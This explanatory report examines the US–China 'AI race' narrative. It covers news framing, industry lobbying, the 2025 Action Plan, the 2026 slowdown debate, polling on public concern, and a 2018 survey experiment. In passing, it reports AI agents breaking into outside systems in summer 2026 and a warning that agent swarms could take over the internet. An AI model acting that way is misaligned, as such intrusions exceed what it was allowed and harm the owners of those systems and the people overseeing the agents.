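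Some of the harms found in election research may not carry over to AI news. Voters can lose trust in a politician whom reporters portray as a tactician, but it is not obvious that readers would lose trust in an AI company described as ahead of its rivals. Horse-race coverage of elections also relies on opinion polls, which reporters can misreport. The closest equivalent in AI news is the benchmark, a standard test on which developers compare their models. Reporters can misread benchmark scores too, but the election studies do not measure how often they do.

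CSET's figures allow a rough check of the claim that race stories leave out what is at stake. The 3,207 articles with a frame used 3,540 frames in total, so at most 333 articles used more than one. At least 80 per cent of the Competition articles therefore contained none of the other three frames, and probably said little about mass unemployment or killer robots. But at least 98 per cent of all AI articles also contained none of those three frames, so nearly all other news about AI probably said little about these two dangers either.

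## Where the race narrative came from and who spread it

The race narrative spread through American politics from 2017, the year China announced its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Technology executives and defence contractors brought it to Congress and the Pentagon, often while asking for public money or lighter regulation, and the White House opened its 2025 AI Action Plan with it. Speeches, testimony and lobbying papers show who made the argument, when, and what they stood to gain, but not whether it changed anyone's mind, because an official who repeats a lobbyist's words may already have agreed with them.

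### How the phrase caught on

A Google search for "AI arms race" returned fewer than 300 results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by 2018, according to Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding, whom McInerney quotes in *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024). Google's totals are rough, but an error is unlikely to explain so large a rise. Reporters were probably describing AI as a contest before the phrase caught on, since the Competition frame's share in CSET's count had peaked in 2015.

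Some early users of the phrase "AI arms race" wanted to prevent one. In an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in 2015, Stuart Russell, Stephen Hawking and other signatories called starting a military AI arms race a bad idea.

In 2017 China's State Council published its plan to lead in AI by 2030. The same year, Vladimir Putin said that the nation that leads in AI would "become the ruler of the world". *Killer Apps* (2019), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, quotes his remark. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, a Pentagon report warned that the United States could lose its superiority if it gave China access to the same technologies.

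The AI Now Institute keeps a timeline of the narrative. McInerney gathered material for it in 2022 and 2023 by setting daily Google alerts for eight phrases, such as "AI arms race" and "China US AI competition", and picking out relevant articles, mainly from American media. Because the alerts searched specifically for race stories, the timeline shows who used the narrative and when, but not how common it was. The institute concludes that the narrative grew from an occasional talking point into an established position, with organisations devoted to it.

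The most important of these was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress set it up in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it. In its final report in 2021, the commission warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. It also warned that the concentration of the AI industry in a few firms threatened American competitiveness. According to AI Now, the funding bills that followed did little about that concentration. When the commission closed, Schmidt continued its work through a private body, the Special Competitive Studies Project.

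*Yellow Techno-Peril* argues that American coverage often turns a dispute between two governments into a clash of civilisations, much as Americans wrote about Japan in the 1980s. This can extend suspicion from the Chinese state to people of Chinese descent in the United States. McInerney interpreted the language of selected articles, so the paper shows that the theme exists but not what share of coverage contains it. *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (Povolny, 2025) gives a later example from Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, who told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China".

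### Who made the argument, and what they wanted

The examples in the table come from AI Now, Transformer and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article on how the race is used as an argument against regulation.

| Year | Who | What they said | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, to US intelligence officials | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding |
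| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, to the Senate | Restrictions would make America fall behind Chinese competitors | Freedom to develop technology such as facial recognition |
| 2019 | Sheryl Sandberg of Facebook | China will not break up its own technology companies | No break-up of American ones |
| 2021 | CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google | Antitrust bills would undermine American technology leadership | Defeat of the bills |
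| 2022 | US Chamber of Commerce | America is in a global race with China to lead in AI | Changes to a federal privacy bill |
| 2024 | A campaign funded by Andreessen Horowitz | A California bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of the bill, which required safety tests |
| 2025 | OpenAI, to the White House | China's Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" | More data centers, government use of AI and looser copyright rules |

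Some of these people clearly prepared the argument in advance. An Associated Press photograph of Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 hearing shows the reply "break up strengthens Chinese companies", for use if a senator proposed splitting up Facebook. After CCIA's paper, twelve former senior security officials signed a similarly worded letter. AI Now cites a Politico investigation that found all twelve had ties to organisations that large technology companies supported or worked with.

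Defence contractors had a more direct interest. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

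*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares this lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. But self-interested claims can still be true. One official who looked into Altman's story concluded that it was a sales pitch, though nobody disputes that China published a plan to lead in AI. Many officials also seem to have believed in the race. Transformer cites Axios reporters who wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with senior Biden officials came back to China, and officials had less reason to pretend in private.

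There is little evidence that lobbying persuaded politicians. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often appealed to rivalry between countries. The witnesses also linked lightly regulated AI to American values, and several senators then repeated that link. This comes closest to showing influence, though the senators may have held the view before the hearings.

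Appeals to the race have also failed. In July 2021 President Biden signed an order declaring that the country should not respond to foreign monopolies by tolerating domestic ones. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that America would lose to China without it. The House passed the ban, but it never became law.

People who believe in a race disagree about what the government should do about China. Anthropic cited the race to argue for keeping advanced chips from Chinese companies. Nvidia, which makes the chips, said America wins by sharing its technology, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips.

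AI Now and Transformer criticise the narrative, so they had reason to look for self-interested uses of it. Transformer's article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the narrative's best-known critics. The article also discloses that Transformer's main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for some of the research centres that shaped Biden's China policy.

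### The AI Action Plan

Three days after taking office in January 2025, Trump signed an order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and asked for a plan to achieve it. AI companies sent suggestions in March. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentions China more than 30 times in its submission and uses the rivalry to support every proposal. Abiri quotes Google on a "global AI competition" and Anthropic in support of strengthening America's "dominance".

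The companies wrote after the order, so their submissions can't be the source of its language. They may have repeated the president's words to get a hearing. Their earlier lobbying or personal ties could still have influenced the order. Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's chief advisers on AI, had been a managing director at Scale AI.

The plan, which came out in July, opens with a sentence about a race for global dominance. It calls for fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction of data centers, pressure on states not to regulate AI, and more government purchases, especially by the Pentagon. Many officials under Biden had thought the United States would win the race by reaching AGI first. Trump's advisers disagreed about whether AGI was near, and Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology.

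### Why the narrative might be dangerous even without a race

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) examined the risks of race rhetoric separately from those of an actual race. People act on what they believe about a rival, so a mistaken belief that the rival is racing can do much of the same harm as a correct one.

They worried that developers would cut corners on safety. Suppose a laboratory thinks it is six months ahead of a Chinese competitor and needs six months to test its new model. If second place means defeat, testing looks like giving up the lead, even if the competitor is working on something else. Abiri gives the example of Google, which in 2025 dropped its 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons and said that democracies should lead in a global competition.

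The narrative can also discourage open debate. Deciding where to use AI and who should control it takes time and involves many people. When people see speed as a patriotic duty, anyone who asks for more time may appear to be helping the other side. Something like this happened in 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with two Chinese scientists and called for cooperation on regulation. The head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said lawmakers like him were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

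Finally, the narrative could make conflict more likely. A government that expects its rival to seize a decisive advantage may treat the rival's precautions as preparations for an attack, and make similar preparations itself. There is a precedent in the nuclear arms race. *Yellow Techno-Peril* cites Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, who argue that the United States built many of its nuclear weapons because it wrongly believed that first Nazi Germany and then the Soviet Union had overtaken it.

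Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh described how these harms could happen but did not measure how often they do. Correcting a false belief would not always help. Rivals may relax if they learn that they are far apart, but take more risks if they learn that they are nearly level.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) criticise racing even if the race is real. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. If both assumptions hold, Katzke and Futerman argue, a rival has strong reason to stop the leader before it succeeds, perhaps by force. The leader therefore has strong reason to hurry, which makes a loss of control more likely.

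### Is the narrative true?

Some actions of the US and Chinese governments support the race narrative. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips, expressly to slow China's progress. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites reports that the Bank of China announced an investment of one trillion yuan in AI and that China told its leading AI specialists to avoid travelling to the United States. The two countries also compete to have other countries adopt their technology and standards. Journalists have to mention this rivalry to explain the chip restrictions.

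Abiri writes that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. He takes this as proof that no lead lasts long enough to justify giving up safety rules, but a shrinking gap is also what one would expect in a race.

Experts disagree more about military AI, partly because they define an arms race differently. The Conversation's *China and the US are racing to develop AI weapons* (2018) described a high-tech arms race that was becoming harder to restrain. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted many arms races among many countries, rather than the duel between the US and China portrayed in the media, because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denied that there was an arms race. But he thought the military competition was real, and that belief in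 an arms race could lead militaries to use AI they had not properly tested.

The main objection is that the narrative misdescribes what China wants. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in 2025. In his view, the race to AGI is mainly one among American companies. Transformer gives several reasons to agree:

- China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI.
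- The government has not tried to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a state project to build AGI would probably require.
- The Chinese company Zhipu AI, which says it wants to build AGI, has raised about $2 billion in all. Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.
- The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less momentous.

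Some of these points are stronger than others. A government need not publish its most ambitious plans, and Chinese companies may spend less because American controls limit the chips they can buy. The lack of centralised computing power is better evidence, since a project of that size would be hard to hide. Chinese views may also be changing. In October 2025 NBC News reported that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

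The objection is therefore a good one against the claim that the Chinese state is sprinting towards AGI, but it does little to refute the claim that the two countries are rivals in AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel forced to if the race narrative takes hold.

### How people in China describe the competition

In *Beyond the AI Race*, an essay from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao accepts that the two countries compete but thinks "race" is the wrong word. She argues that it hides how much they depend on each other's supply chains, talent and open-source software, rewards speed over safety, and leads each side to see the other's gains as its own losses. Her most original point is that if an AI system malfunctions and disrupts something in the other country, officials who already expect hostility may take the failure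 for an attack, and may have little time to find out whether it was one. She recommends small steps, such as exchanges on safety testing and a way for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents.

Chinese officials usually talk about AI as a source of economic growth. Transformer quotes an article by the country's top economic planning body that compares AI to the steam engine and electricity. State media are more combative when Americans propose limits. The Russian state outlet Sputnik summarized a report from China's Global Times in *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), which quotes Chinese experts who see the race as something the United States is doing to China. They say that Americans for and against a slowdown both want to contain China.

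Statements like these, aimed partly at foreign readers, reveal little about the leadership's plans. But American rhetoric does seem to affect debate in China. At a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the AI Action Plan came out, one Chinese participant said the plan's first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

### The president and the companies in 2026

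In September 2026 some of the companies that had warned about China asked for a slowdown, and President Trump gave China as his reason for refusing. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow the growth in their models' abilities so that safety work could keep up. Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports that Trump replied that whoever wins with AI wins. Trump also called the warnings a hoax.

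Amodei had not given up the idea of a race. In 2023 he told Congress that a pause would only hand power to America's adversaries. In 2026 he still wanted to keep chips from China, and according to Al Bayan's *ترامب يرفض فرملة الذكاء الاصطناعي.. والصين في قلب السباق* he insisted that any American slowdown last no longer than America's lead. The Global Times called his proposals Cold War thinking, while China's foreign ministry asked for cooperation on the risks. Trump had set up voluntary government testing of advanced models in June. The two men disagreed less about whether America should stay ahead than about how much of its lead it could give up for safety.

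News stories often carried both positions. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* sets Trump's remarks beside Amodei's warning that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. It also quotes Sacks, who accused Amodei of using safety to seek rules that would hold back newer rivals. Critics had for years made a different accusation, that companies cited China to avoid regulation.

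An agreement with China would weaken the argument that only one side would slow down. Kommersant's *Трамп отверг замедление развития ИИ из-за угрозы уничтожения человечества* cites an expert who expects any deal to be mild and hard to enforce, because Americans may see limits as a handicap and the Chinese may see them as a way to preserve America's lead. Later in September, after Xi Jinping visited the White House, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, much as Xiao had suggested. Washington called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

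## Whether concern rises and falls with the news

Worry about AI in the United States jumped between December 2022 and August 2023, as news about AI was multiplying. The coverage may not have caused the increase, because people were also trying ChatGPT for themselves and hearing AI researchers call for a pause. In later polls, concern does not follow the news closely. After the incidents of summer 2026, YouGov reported that concern was rising quickly, while Quinnipiac found almost no change since March in how many people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Surveys that ask people about their media habits find only modest links between those habits and views of AI.

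### The jump of 2023

Concern rose by 14 points in Pew's polls, and articles about AI on widely read news sites became about six times as common after ChatGPT's release. News coverage is one explanation for the rise in concern. Another is first-hand use, since a copywriter who watched ChatGPT draft an advertisement could see for herself that her job might change. A third is the warnings in the open letters of March and May 2023.

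Pew's polls cannot separate these explanations because the first was taken within weeks of ChatGPT's release and the second after both letters. If Pew had asked the same question in February 2023 and found that most of the rise had already happened, the letters could not have caused most of it. Local officials also grew more favourable to regulation between 2022 and 2023, but that survey has the same limitation because its two waves were taken before and after the same events.

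The explanations also overlap. Most people who knew about the letters probably heard of them through the news, and many people probably tried ChatGPT because of something they had read. Even a monthly poll could not fully separate the effect of a warning from the effect of the news coverage of it.

A single joint rise in news coverage and worry about AI is in effect one observation, and anything else that rose in the same months fits it equally well, including American interest rates, which nobody thinks made people afraid of AI. Better evidence would come from a period in which coverage rose and fell several times and worry followed it each time. But comparable opinion data on AI over many years is rare, and most surveys are snapshots, according to Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics. The few exceptions it found include two YouGov questions, asked twice a year,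 on whether workers fear automation of their own jobs and whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence.

McClain and Park found that concern kept rising among adults under 30 long after most of the rise among older people was over. The burst of news after ChatGPT also cannot by itself explain this difference.

### Whether using AI makes people worry

More recent polls give limited evidence about first-hand use. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) reports that Americans have grown more pessimistic about AI as their use of it has increased. Quinnipiac also found use and pessimism rising together between April 2025 and March 2026. The share who had used AI tools to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 per cent, the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33 to 27 per cent, and the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 per cent.

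Two other results in the Quinnipiac University Poll suggest that bad experiences with the tools did not turn people against AI. Trust in the information AI produces was largely unchanged, and so was the share of people who said AI affected their daily lives. If repeated wrong answers had been the cause, trust should have fallen.

AI use and pessimism about AI may also have grown among different people. In the Annenberg survey, heavy users were less likely than other adults to expect AI to harm the country. This does not support the view that using AI makes people worry, but it does not show that use reassures them either, since people who like AI may use it more.

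Pessimism about AI's effect on jobs grew sharply during the same year. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 per cent, and the share of workers concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21 to 30 per cent. In Gallup's polling, the share expecting fewer American jobs within ten years rose less, from 73 per cent in 2025 to 79 per cent in 2026, but it rose 13 points among adults under 30. Young people looking for a first job may be reacting to the labour market as much as to news about AI, but these polls cannot separate the two influences.

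Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that attitudes to AI in surveys by Bentley University and Gallup improved for two years before worsening. In 2026 nearly 40 per cent of adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 per cent a year earlier. If someone had counted articles in the same way throughout those years, this fall and rise in concern could be used to test the influence of the news. Ryazanov and colleagues' count stops in May 2023, so it cannot show whether coverage became calmer while attitudes improved.

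### The incidents of summer 2026

The summer of 2026 looks like a better test, because the news was sudden and alarming. AI agents had broken into outside systems, and in September the heads of leading companies asked for a slowdown. Two polls that month gave different impressions of how the public had reacted.

The Economist and YouGov polled Americans from 18 to 21 September, and YouGov summed up the result by saying that many expected big benefits from AI but that concerns were "rising quickly". Democrats were nearly twice as likely as Republicans to call the risks very serious. Less than a week later, Quinnipiac repeated its question about harm and good in daily life:

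| Effect expected in daily life | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

The 2-point fall since March is well within the margin of error. Quinnipiac gives a margin of 3.3 points for its March poll of 1,397 adults, after allowing for weighting. If weighting reduced the September poll's precision by as much, the margin for the change is about 5 points, given that poll's sample of 1,202 adults. The true change could therefore be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3, so a large rise in pessimism over the summer is unlikely.

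Timing cannot explain the difference between the pollsters, because both polls followed the break-ins and the calls for a slowdown. The questions they asked probably explain much of it. An AI agent that breaks into a company's computers gives people reason to think AI's risks are serious, but it does not change how useful AI is for writing an e-mail. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 per cent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so at least 20 per cent had this concern without expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

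The answer options also affect whether a poll detects a change in concern. Someone who already expected more harm than good in March and became much more frightened over the summer would give Quinnipiac the same answer both times. On a scale of seriousness, the same person might move from "somewhat" to "very". Quinnipiac reported no earlier figure for its question on human survival, so that question cannot show whether fear of extreme outcomes grew.

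Whether concern seems to be rising also depends on the starting point. Quinnipiac's series rose 9 points between April 2025 and September 2026, but the whole increase came before the summer, so the incidents cannot have caused it.

The party figures from the Economist poll cover one long weekend, so they cannot show a trend, but another YouGov question was asked in both 2023 and 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 to 61 per cent between those years, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent.

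Liberals and conservatives lived through the same events, so the amount of AI news cannot be the whole explanation. They may have followed different outlets, or heard the same news and trusted different people's interpretation of it. President Trump called the warnings a hoax, which could have reassured his supporters and alarmed his opponents. A comparison of only two years also cannot show whether liberals' concern rose steadily or jumped in the summer of 2026.

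Surveying the same people before and after the incidents would have been more informative. Another wave of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's panel survey, which last ran in June and July, would show who changed their minds, especially if respondents were also asked what they had heard about the break-ins.

### Newspapers and the public agenda in Sweden

News coverage might also raise the priority people give AI without making them more worried. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of who was putting AI on the agenda in Sweden before and after ChatGPT. They searched the opinion pages of leading newspapers from January 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 articles that mentioned AI, but only 74 that were about it. Three researchers divided the 74 among themselves and recorded whether each article's main argument concerned a short-term risk (such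 as biased facial recognition), a long-term or existential risk, or no risk.

| Authors | Short-term risk | Long-term risk | No risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 14 | 8 | 9 | 31 |
| Industry | 6 | 1 | 9 | 15 (see below) |
| Industry and academics together | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 (see below) |
| Non-governmental organisations | 5 | 0 | 4 | 10 (see below) |
| Politicians | 3 | 0 | 9 | 14 (see below) |

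The last column gives the totals that Bruinsma and colleagues report. Every group's total except the academics' differs by one or two from the sum of its row, although both sets of figures add up to 74 articles. Small differences between groups therefore mean little, but academics clearly wrote the most.

The number of articles rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, and those on short-term risks increased most. Eleven articles centred on long-term risk, of which one mathematician wrote four and politicians wrote none. Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics, not politicians, were leading the debate, which is unusual in Sweden, where parties have traditionally shaped opinion. Earlier research found, for example, that Swedish voters followed their parties' representatives on computers and robotics in the 1980s and 1990s.

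The study did not measure public opinion. For evidence that news coverage affects it, Bruinsma and colleagues rely on earlier Swedish research by Shehata and Strömbäck, who found that the public came to see issues as more important when traditional news media covered them more, but found no such effect for issues with little coverage. AI could follow the same pattern, but American voters still rank it well below the cost of living after years of heavy coverage. The effect may also be weaker in the United States, where people have more news outlets and can avoid subjects that don't interest them.

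### People's own media habits

Researchers can also ask whether people who follow more news think differently about AI, instead of comparing national totals. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) did this in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, using a probability panel to survey 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. Both times, respondents said how far they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. Their answers gave each person a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

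In the spring, respondents also reported how often they followed technology news, watched science fiction and talked about new technology. The researchers then estimated how well these habits predicted autumn support among people with the same support in the spring. In simplified form, their result was:

autumn support = 0.48 × spring support + 0.10 × technology news + other factors

How often people followed technology news was measured on four levels, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day, and the most frequent followers were 0.3 points more favourable than the least frequent. Science fiction and conversation about technology had no clear effect separately, but they did in combination. Among science fiction fans, the model predicted a score of 1.77 for those who regularly talked about technology and 2.65 for those who never did. Such combinations explained less than one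 additional percentage point of the variation in support, and Brewer and colleagues warn against making too much of them.

The researchers suggest that the news made people more favourable to AI because most coverage was favourable. Of 114 stories from the period, 55 per cent presented AI as progress and 33 per cent as dangerous or out of control. If they are right, the more alarming coverage after ChatGPT should have weakened or reversed the link between news and support for AI, but the study cannot show whether it did. The study also measured support for AI, and people can support AI while worrying about it a good deal.

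*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from after ChatGPT's release. It uses an Annenberg panel to compare views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general, on questions such as whether the scientists are trustworthy and whether their work has unintended consequences. The table shows how much of the variation in respondents' views political ideology predicted, both alone and together with media habits.

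| Views of | Ideology alone | Ideology and media habits |
|---|---|---|
| Climate scientists, 2023 | 31% | 49% |
| Scientists in general, 2024 | 20% | 35% |
| Scientists in general, 2025 | 17% | 38% |
| AI scientists, 2024 | 7% | 17% |
| AI scientists, 2025 | 2% | 7% |

Media habits thus added about 18 points for climate scientists but only about 5 for AI scientists in 2025. The panel had reported its media habits in March 2023. Any later change in those habits would not explain the low figure for AI, because the 2023 answers still helped to predict views of scientists in general.

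The news could still have had a large effect on opinion about AI, because the percentages describe differences between people, not changes that everyone shares. If every outlet ran the same frightening stories and all Americans became equally more worried, media habits would not predict who was more worried, even though the news had caused the whole change. Media habits predict views on climate science well because partisan outlets tell their audiences different things.

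People who used centrist outlets or social media more had slightly better opinions of AI scientists in both years. There was therefore no clear sign that the positive link Brewer and colleagues found had reversed, although people can think well of AI scientists without supporting the technology.

The political divide over AI may have reversed. In 2020 Republicans became less supportive of AI than Democrats did, and in 2024 and 2025 conservatives rated AI scientists lower than liberals did. By 2026 liberals were more likely than conservatives to fear that AI would end humanity. The surveys asked different questions, but a possible reversal makes it risky to apply findings from 2020 to the present.

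### When worry comes first

Suppose an illustrator begins to fear that AI will take her work, so she subscribes to a newsletter about AI and follows every new model. A year later she tells a pollster that she follows AI news closely and is very worried. The survey would show a link between news and worry, but in her case the worry led her to follow the news, which is called reverse causation. What she reads may then worry her more, so the effect can run in both directions.

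Selection is a related problem, because people who follow AI news differ from other people before they read any of it. A programmer may follow AI news because of his job and worry because of what he sees at work, without the news having changed his mind.

In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 50 per cent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31 per cent of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also more excited, by 44 to 12 per cent. Learning about AI could produce both feelings, but people with strong feelings about AI also have more reason to learn about it.

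Comparisons over time have the same problem. Editors commission more stories about AI when readers are anxious about it, so coverage may follow worry as well as cause it. Panels that measure both news use and worry at each interview can help show which tends to change first. Brewer and colleagues asked about media habits only in the spring, so they could not check whether people changed what they read or watched after turning against AI.

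Selection may also explain part of the 0.3-point difference in the autumn. Followers of technology news were already more favourable in the spring, and because three survey questions measure attitudes imperfectly, the spring score may not have captured all of that earlier difference.

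## Experiments on messages about AI risk and the AI race

Experiments assign messages to people at random, so those who already worry about AI cannot sort themselves into one group by choosing alarming news. In the experiment that came closest to testing the race narrative, an argument for staying ahead of China did not increase Americans' support for investing in military AI, and a warning about war slightly reduced it. Experiments with other messages about AI have mostly found small effects, though a long article about its dangers had a larger one.

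### Three texts about an arms race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the arms race experiment in 2018, as part of a survey published in 2019 by the Center for the Governance of AI, then at the University of Oxford. YouGov interviewed 2,387 American adults and kept a sample of 2,000 that resembled the population. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis in advance, which kept them from trying several analyses and reporting only the most striking one.

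Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on AI for surveillance, weapons and cyber operations. A control group of 510 people read nothing more. The others read one of three short texts:

- The nationalist text (505 people) said that some military and technology leaders wanted far more investment in AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a senior National Security Council official, who compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project, much as Sam Altman had done in 2017.
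- The risks text (493 people) warned that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI that they did not fully understand, and that accidents could escalate to nuclear weapons. It quoted Elon Musk, who called competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.
- The common humanity text (492 people) repeated that warning word for word but ended with Stephen Hawking. He said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, and also that researchers could create it "for the good of the world".

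All respondents then rated two statements, in random order, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. Both statements included a drawback of the proposed policy, unlike many of the later poll questions on racing and safety.

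The mean scores below are calculated from the answers in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*. "Don't know" is counted as an average answer, as in the Center's analysis.

| Text read | Invest more: agree | Disagree | Mean | Cooperate: agree | Disagree | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 13.8% | 0.61 | 48.5% | 15.7% | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 47.8% | 17.0% | 0.54 | 45.9% | 18.5% | 0.46 |
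| Risks | 46.1% | 19.8% | 0.45 | 50.3% | 15.7% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | 12.9% | 0.60 | 51.2% | 15.2% | 0.60 |

Only one of the six possible effects (three texts, each tested on two statements) was larger than chance would normally produce. People who read the risks text supported military investment less than the control group did. The nationalist text, which made the usual case for racing, did not raise support for investment. Its readers supported both statements slightly less than the control group did, but by no more than chance could explain.

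### How large the effect was

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the Center for the Governance of AI's chapter on this experiment, reports that the risks text reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. This figure is the relative fall in the mean score, from 0.61 to 0.45. The share of respondents who agreed was only 3.3 percentage points lower than in the control group.

The average answer fell by about a sixth of a step on the five-point scale. A percentage fall means little on this scale because the position of zero is arbitrary. If the answers had run from 1 to 5 instead of −2 to +2, the same change would have been a fall from 3.61 to 3.45, or about 5 per cent. Most of the change was at the ends of the scale, with the share who strongly agreed 5 percentage points lower than in the control group and the share who disagreed 6 points higher.

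The effect may also be partly luck. Based on the published answers, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 0.14 points, so the true fall could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.30. If the text had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about 1.6 per cent of the time. But with six comparisons, the probability that at least one would differ this much by chance is about 9 per cent. The Center for the Governance of AI ran many tests on other questions in the survey, so its *Appendix C* applies a stricter standard of significance to them.

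The common humanity text gives another reason for doubt. It contained the same warning about accidents and nuclear escalation, yet its readers supported military investment as much as the control group did. If the warning itself changed opinions, it should have done so among readers of both texts. Perhaps Musk's mention of a world war changed opinions, or Hawking's more hopeful ending offset the warning.

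The texts also named the people they quoted, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an argument from the effect of the person making it. Some message tests avoid this problem, such as the one in the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, which showed voters quotations from prominent people with strong views on AI but left out their names.

Two features of the survey could have made the effects look smaller than they were. First, even the control group read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore measured how an argument about the arms race affects people who have just heard of one, not how the race narrative affects people who would otherwise not have thought of AI as a race.

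The second is a question that the appendix prints before the experiment. It asked 766 of the 2,000 respondents to rate a US-China arms race as a problem for governments and companies to manage, and the description they read contained the main warning of the risks text, nearly word for word. If the survey followed the order in the appendix, more than a third of the sample, spread across all four groups, had seen that warning before the experiment began.

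### Support for investment and cooperation together

Respondents' answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), even though the statements sound like opposites. A correlation of −1 would mean that people who favoured one policy always opposed the other to a matching degree, and 0 would mean that a person's answer to one statement gave no indication of their answer to the other.

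According to the chapter, 29 per cent of those who favoured cooperation also wanted more military investment. That is hard to reconcile with a near-zero correlation between the two answers. About half of all respondents wanted more investment, so about half of cooperation's supporters should have wanted it too. The 29 per cent makes more sense as a share of all respondents, which would mean that about six in ten supporters of cooperation also wanted more investment.

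The correlation was −0.12 among readers of the risks text, which the Center for the Governance of AI interprets as a sign that they were more likely to see the policies as mutually exclusive. It was −0.06 in the control group, and with about 500 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. Even a correlation of −0.12 means one answer predicts less than 2 per cent of the variation in the other.

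Americans who wanted to both compete and cooperate with China in 2018 resemble those who later told pollsters that their country should lead in AI and also put safety first. In 2018, the same people rated both policies on the same scale, with a drawback attached to each. This makes it less likely that the apparent contradiction in the later polls comes only from asking about the two aims in different ways.

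A smaller experiment in the same survey may help explain why the nationalist text had so little effect. Half the sample rated American AI research and the other half rated Chinese AI research, so nobody compared the two directly. In the first group, 46 per cent called American research above average or the best in the world, and in the second, 53 per cent said the same of Chinese research. Respondents may therefore have already seen China as a serious competitor without the text telling them so.

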